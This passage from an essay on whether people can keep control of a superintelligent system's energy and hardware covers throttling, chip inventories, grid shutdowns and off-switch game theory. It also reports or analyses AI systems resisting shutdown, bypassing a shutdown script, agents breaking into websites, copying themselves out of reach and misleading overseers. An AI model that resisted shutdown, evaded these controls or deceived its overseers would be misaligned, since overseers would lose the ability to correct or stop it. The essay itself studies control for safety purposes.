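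Memory sets a separate limit on the number of copies. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the brain's storage at between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ bits. By NVIDIA's figures, a megawatt of its chips has about 120 terabytes of their fastest memory, enough for roughly one such brain at the high end of that range and nearly a thousand at the low end. Only identical copies could share much of this memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend allowing a safe system no more than 10 gigabytes, far less than the 288 on a single Rubin chip. Their reason is that English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes in compressed form and a system should not carry all of it.

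Operators can also slow a running system by lowering its power or clock speed, so that people can keep up with it more easily. Limiting the clock directly works better than limiting the power. In a simple model of a chip, power rises with the cube of clock speed because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage, so halving the power would slow the chip by only about a fifth.

A throttled system can still finish a long plan. Cannell notes that an AI system doesn't age and can be patient. At a thousandth of its speed, it would need nearly three years to do what had taken a day. Operators who want to limit the total amount of thought need to limit the system's total energy use as well as its power. They could allow one megawatt-hour per question and cut the power once that was used up. On NVIDIA's chips, that would be enough for the equivalent of 67 days of one person's thought at Carlsmith's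 middle estimate, but the figure runs from 16 hours to 18 years across his range.

An energy cap is firmest on physical work that the system does with its own supply. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes about 20 billion joules, so a system with one megawatt could make at most about four tonnes a day, even if it spent no energy on thinking. Nautilus quotes Aschenbrenner's picture of robot factories that build more robot factories until they cover the Nevada desert. Four tonnes of steel a day would supply little of that construction, and intelligence could not reduce the energy needed below the physical minimum. The robots would first have to find another source of power, such as solar panels not counted in the original supply.

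However, a robot arm with a motor no stronger than a hairdryer's could press a button, so its operators would have to keep it away from the controls of more powerful machines.

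## Whether people can keep hold of the energy and hardware

A cap on energy and hardware limits a system only as long as people can enforce it. Custody here means people's continuing power to grant, reduce or withdraw the system's energy and hardware. A landlord who owns the only water main to a house has this kind of power over the tenant, but loses it if the tenant digs a well.

To keep custody of a superintelligent system, people would have to:

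- know where it runs;
- notice when something has gone wrong;
- act before the damage is done;
- reach every copy;
- accept the cost of stopping it;
- decide whether to stop it without relying on its advice.

A system trying to escape would have to defeat only one of these six. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. Nobody knows the real chances, and the failures probably wouldn't be independent. For example, an intruder in a data centre's network might hide a copy and silence an alarm at the same time.

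### Why a system might avoid being switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers took special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. As in Hinton's argument, the robot would try to stay on as a means to its goal, because it can't play chess when it is off. Russell makes the same point about a robot that has to fetch coffee.

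*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formal version of the argument. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or try to press it itself. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps running and none if it doesn't. If there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button, leaving it alone is worth an expected 5 units. If interfering cuts that chance to 10%, interfering is worth 9. Thornley proves from six assumptions that an agent that prefers the results of staying on will reliably interfere.

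He assumes that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. An agent that counted tampering itself as a loss of more than 4 units would leave the button alone in this example. Thorstad also describes his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds in the street but drops them when he asks. A system might similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asked it to stop.

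Thorstad's wider objection is that a system may have many goals. Staying on may help with most of them but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also defeat many possible goals, and the argument has to account for this to show that a system would resist shutdown when it was about to cause one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that resistance to shutdown mostly answers the objection that people could switch off a system that aims to disempower them, and that somebody still has to show that systems are likely to have such aims.

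*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds a limited but important truth in the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. But it proves that no suitable notion of power ranks all the options an agent might face, so the idea often can't be used to predict what the agent will do. In experiments, some AI models have bypassed a shutdown script to finish a task, although clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behaviour.

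These objections weaken the claim that almost any system would resist, but they offer little reassurance to someone guarding a particular system without knowing its goals.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot is designed to satisfy its human overseer's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the overseer to either let it proceed or switch it off.

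Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Turning itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an overseer who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because he blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

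0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is worth 5 if the overseer errs one time in ten, but only 2, the same as acting at once, if he errs four times in ten. The robot therefore gains by deferring only while the error rate e is below 0.4.

The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better when

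e < 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone, so the robot gains from its off switch only if the overseer makes fewer mistakes than the robot would. At p = 0.6, a rather careless overseer is good enough, but at p = 0.99 the overseer must be right more than 99% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with a perfectly rational overseer never has a reason to disable its off switch, and that it benefits from the switch if its planned action might be either good or bad. But if the robot is certain what the overseer wants, letting the overseer decide is its best choice only if the overseer is perfectly rational. For example, they say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch.

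Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain would be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this inefficiency grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn what people want only from the overseer's decision, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A system trained on much of the internet has many other sources of information, and a robot with even one might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

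### When the system knows more than its overseer

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

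| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Even a helpful assistant with a rational user therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking her.

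Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI system which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. Giving the human more information can make the system defer less. A superintelligent system would often know nearly everything its overseer knew, which is when it would have the least reason to defer.

All of these results assume that the system's goals match its overseer's. If they conflict, the system has no reason to value the overseer's judgment, and it would leave the off switch alone only if it couldn't reach it or expected to lose by trying. The off-switch game can help engineers design a cooperative system, but people also need to be able to keep hold of the energy and hardware when a system doesn't cooperate.

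### Keeping account of the chips

The most developed proposals for keeping hold of energy and hardware start with hardware. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent companies from building superintelligence, but his proposals would also help people limit AI systems already in use. Developers would measure and report all the computation they used to train and run AI models, and others would verify the figures. Governments would set hard caps on the computation used for training, to limit how capable a model becomes, and for operation, to limit how fast it runs.

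Laws and security features inside the chips, similar to those in modern phones, would enforce these caps. Aguirre considers this practical because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superior intelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries jointly halt dangerous advances while people keep using current, safe AI applications. Countries could monitor each other partly by treating advanced chips somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear weapons. They could track shipments, inspect stocks, and require chips to report their location.

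An inventory of chips would have to be very accurate. If there were a million NVIDIA Rubin chips, an inventory that was 99% complete would miss 10,000. That is enough for a 25-megawatt data centre, or 40,000 brain-equivalents at Carlsmith's middle estimate. Better algorithms would steadily increase what the missing chips could do. The inventory would also not count copies of the program, which somebody can carry out of the building on a disk.

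### Conditions on electricity

A large data centre is harder to hide than a crate of chips. It needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection, and its owner has to apply for permits. Governments could require the owner to disclose, before connecting to the grid, which AI systems will run there, who will use them, and how the owner would shut them down. They could also require regular inspections and reserve the right to reduce the power supply in an emergency.

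Utilities already do some of this for other reasons. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's power company, has a separate category for customers who use computers to maintain cryptocurrencies. It can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity provider cut off cryptocurrency miners when its grid was under strain.

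Two hours' notice is reasonable when a grid is short of power, but it would give a system that thought a thousand times faster than people the equivalent of 83 days to prepare. An emergency procedure for AI would therefore have to work without notice.

Control of the grid also has other limits:

- Owners can install generators and batteries, build a private gas plant, divide the work among several sites, or move abroad.
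- Grid operators don't know how to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, so another authority would have to tell them when to act.
- Companies may lobby for thresholds so high that the rules rarely apply.
- A government could use the disclosures to spy on customers or punish its opponents.
- Cutting the power might stop a hospital's computers in the same building or destroy evidence of what the system had done.

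People could deal with private generators by extending the rules to cover them and their fuel. This would still leave systems that can run on scattered ordinary computers, whose electricity use looks normal.

Large data centres also have emergency switches on site to protect people and equipment from fires and electrical faults. These switches work only if staff can reach them, backup power doesn't take over, and the computers don't restart by themselves. An attacker could also target them. The Triton malware was designed to attack industrial safety systems and could have prevented a plant from shutting down safely. A manual off switch is less convenient than a networked one but much harder to attack through software.

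### Hardware secured by proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a stronger safeguard in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023): hardware that provably obeys a specification, so that even a superintelligent system could not make it do anything else. For example, a chip could require a new digital licence every hour to keep running. A mathematical proof would show that its circuit never runs without a valid licence, and sensors would disable the chip if anyone opened it.

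Licences like this would greatly reduce the need to find every copy. If operators stopped renewing them, all copies on such chips would stop within an hour, even those whose location nobody knew. But copies on older chips would keep running, and the system could still try to deceive, bribe or threaten the people who issued the licences.

Andrew Dickson raised a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to a mathematical model of a device, and people have to show separately that the real device matches the model. They would need detailed measurements and repeated inspections, because a component may be faulty, wear out or be vulnerable to an attack that the model leaves out. For instance, an attacker might disturb the chip's voltage so that it skips the licence check. Dickson also doubts that more advanced AI would remove these difficulties.

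His critique is strongest against proofs that a system will do no harm in the world, which are difficult for the same reason as proving that the malaria plan is safe. Proving that a circuit checks a licence is a much smaller task, and engineers already verify parts of chips this way. Such a proof would make an attack harder but would not guarantee that every attack fails.

### Noticing trouble in time

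Even complete control over a system's energy and hardware helps only if somebody decides to use it. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American security officials after a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. One of the most important things they needed to know was who was behind the attack. Until they knew, they could not sensibly decide whether to switch off their own systems, ask a company to do the same, or confront another country.

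Real developers have had the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July on Hugging Face. If those agents had needed an hourly licence, an unsuspecting operator would have renewed it about 168 times in the week between the end of the attack and the discovery.

According to Chin and colleagues, people can also lose control at this stage if their measurements are too coarse or arrive too late, if they cannot reach a decision, or if they act at the wrong time or place. Operators can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on signs that justify a shutdown, such as unexplained traffic on the data line. This will cause some false alarms, and if they are frequent, people may ignore the next one.

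### Reaching every copy

Vox points out that current models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. Their developers know where these copies are. If a system copied itself onto other people's machines, there might be no complete list of the copies.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against a system that had spread around the world.

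Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would send out electromagnetic pulses, which could damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, such a pulse induces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres might have similar protection. The explosions could also ruin the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate.

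Shutting down the internet would hinder the copies from spreading and coordinating. It would also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and other services that depend on it. Vermeer describes several ways to try:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to cooperate.
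- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers, could shut them down. Nine are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numbers directly.
- Engineers could disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. However, there are over a thousand exchanges, as well as private links and satellites.

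None of these methods would delete a single copy. People would also have to hunt for the copies without using the internet themselves.

The last measure is to release other AI programs against the system. Some could spread and use up the computing power that the system's copies need, while others could find the copies and delete them. These programs would do less damage than nuclear explosions, but nobody has built them. They would need to be skilled at breaking into computers and might escape control themselves. Restrictions to control them might also make them too weak to defeat the system, although their makers could give them whole data centres to run on.

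Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but notes that authorities who could identify particular targets would probably do better to use those. Control over the energy and hardware therefore depends heavily on timing. A few electricians might be able to stop the system while every copy is in a known building, but after it has spread, even a government willing to cause enormous damage might fail.

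### The cost of stopping

People might be able to stop a system but be unwilling to pay the price. Suppose a government believes with probability p that a system is about to cause harm H, and that switching it off would prevent this at a cost of C. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the government should switch it off if

p > C / H.

If the harm would be £1 trillion and the shutdown would cost £1 billion, a 0.1% chance of harm is enough to justify shutting the system down. If hospitals, banks and power companies have come to rely on the system, the shutdown might cost £100 billion, and the government would wait until the chance reached 10%. A system that understood this could raise the threshold by making itself useful, and keep suspicion below it.

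Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could reach this point without any attempt to seize power. In Chin and colleagues' summary, ordinary incentives could lead economies, cultures and states to serve human preferences less and less as AI systems take over more of the work. Eventually people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They might still have the breaker and the legal right to use it, but using it could do them too much harm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI systems from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence.

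Governments can lower C in advance. Hospitals can keep simpler software ready and practise using it, and data centres can separate essential services from the system that people may need to stop. These preparations cost money every year and seem wasteful until someone needs them.

Competition also makes stopping less attractive. Suppose two rival countries each run a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm to each country. Switching off one system reduces each country's expected harm by about 50 units. If a country loses 70 units by switching off its own system, stopping alone leaves it about 20 worse off. If both stop, each loses 70 but avoids about 100 in expected harm, so each is about 30 better off. Both would benefit from an agreement to stop, but each would gain by secretly breaking it. Chip inventories and data centre inspections could make an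 agreement more credible by making cheating easier to detect.

### Taking the system's advice

People would naturally ask a superintelligent system to explain its activity logs or estimate what would be lost by switching it off, and its answers would affect whether they stopped it. If the system also managed the alarms and scheduled the data centre's work, a single fault or deception could defeat several requirements for keeping the energy and hardware under human control at once. Since AI systems can already out-persuade champion debaters, an operator shouldn't count on seeing through a bad argument.

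Officials could set the conditions for a shutdown before the system was running and require the system's advocates to make a strong case before anyone relaxed them. Engineers who don't work with the system could read simple meters that it can't alter. But as the system grew more complicated, fewer people could judge its condition without help. Another AI system could give a second opinion, but only if it didn't share the first one's faults or cooperate with it.

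### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's actions in 2026 showed that an AI company could still stop work on its most advanced systems. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported another pause in September. Later that month, the company also dropped its plan to release a new model in October, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

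These decisions are evidence that companies can sometimes pause despite competition. OpenAI accepted delays while its rivals kept developing their own models.

OpenAI's decisions to pause training runs and withhold a model show much less about custody of a superintelligent system. OpenAI managed the computers used for training, and no hospital or bank yet depended on the model. The agents had got past some restraints in their earlier break-ins, but OpenAI did not have to retake its data centres from them before pausing. A far more capable system might foresee a decision to pause it, and might have copies elsewhere and customers who could not do without it by the time its developers decided.
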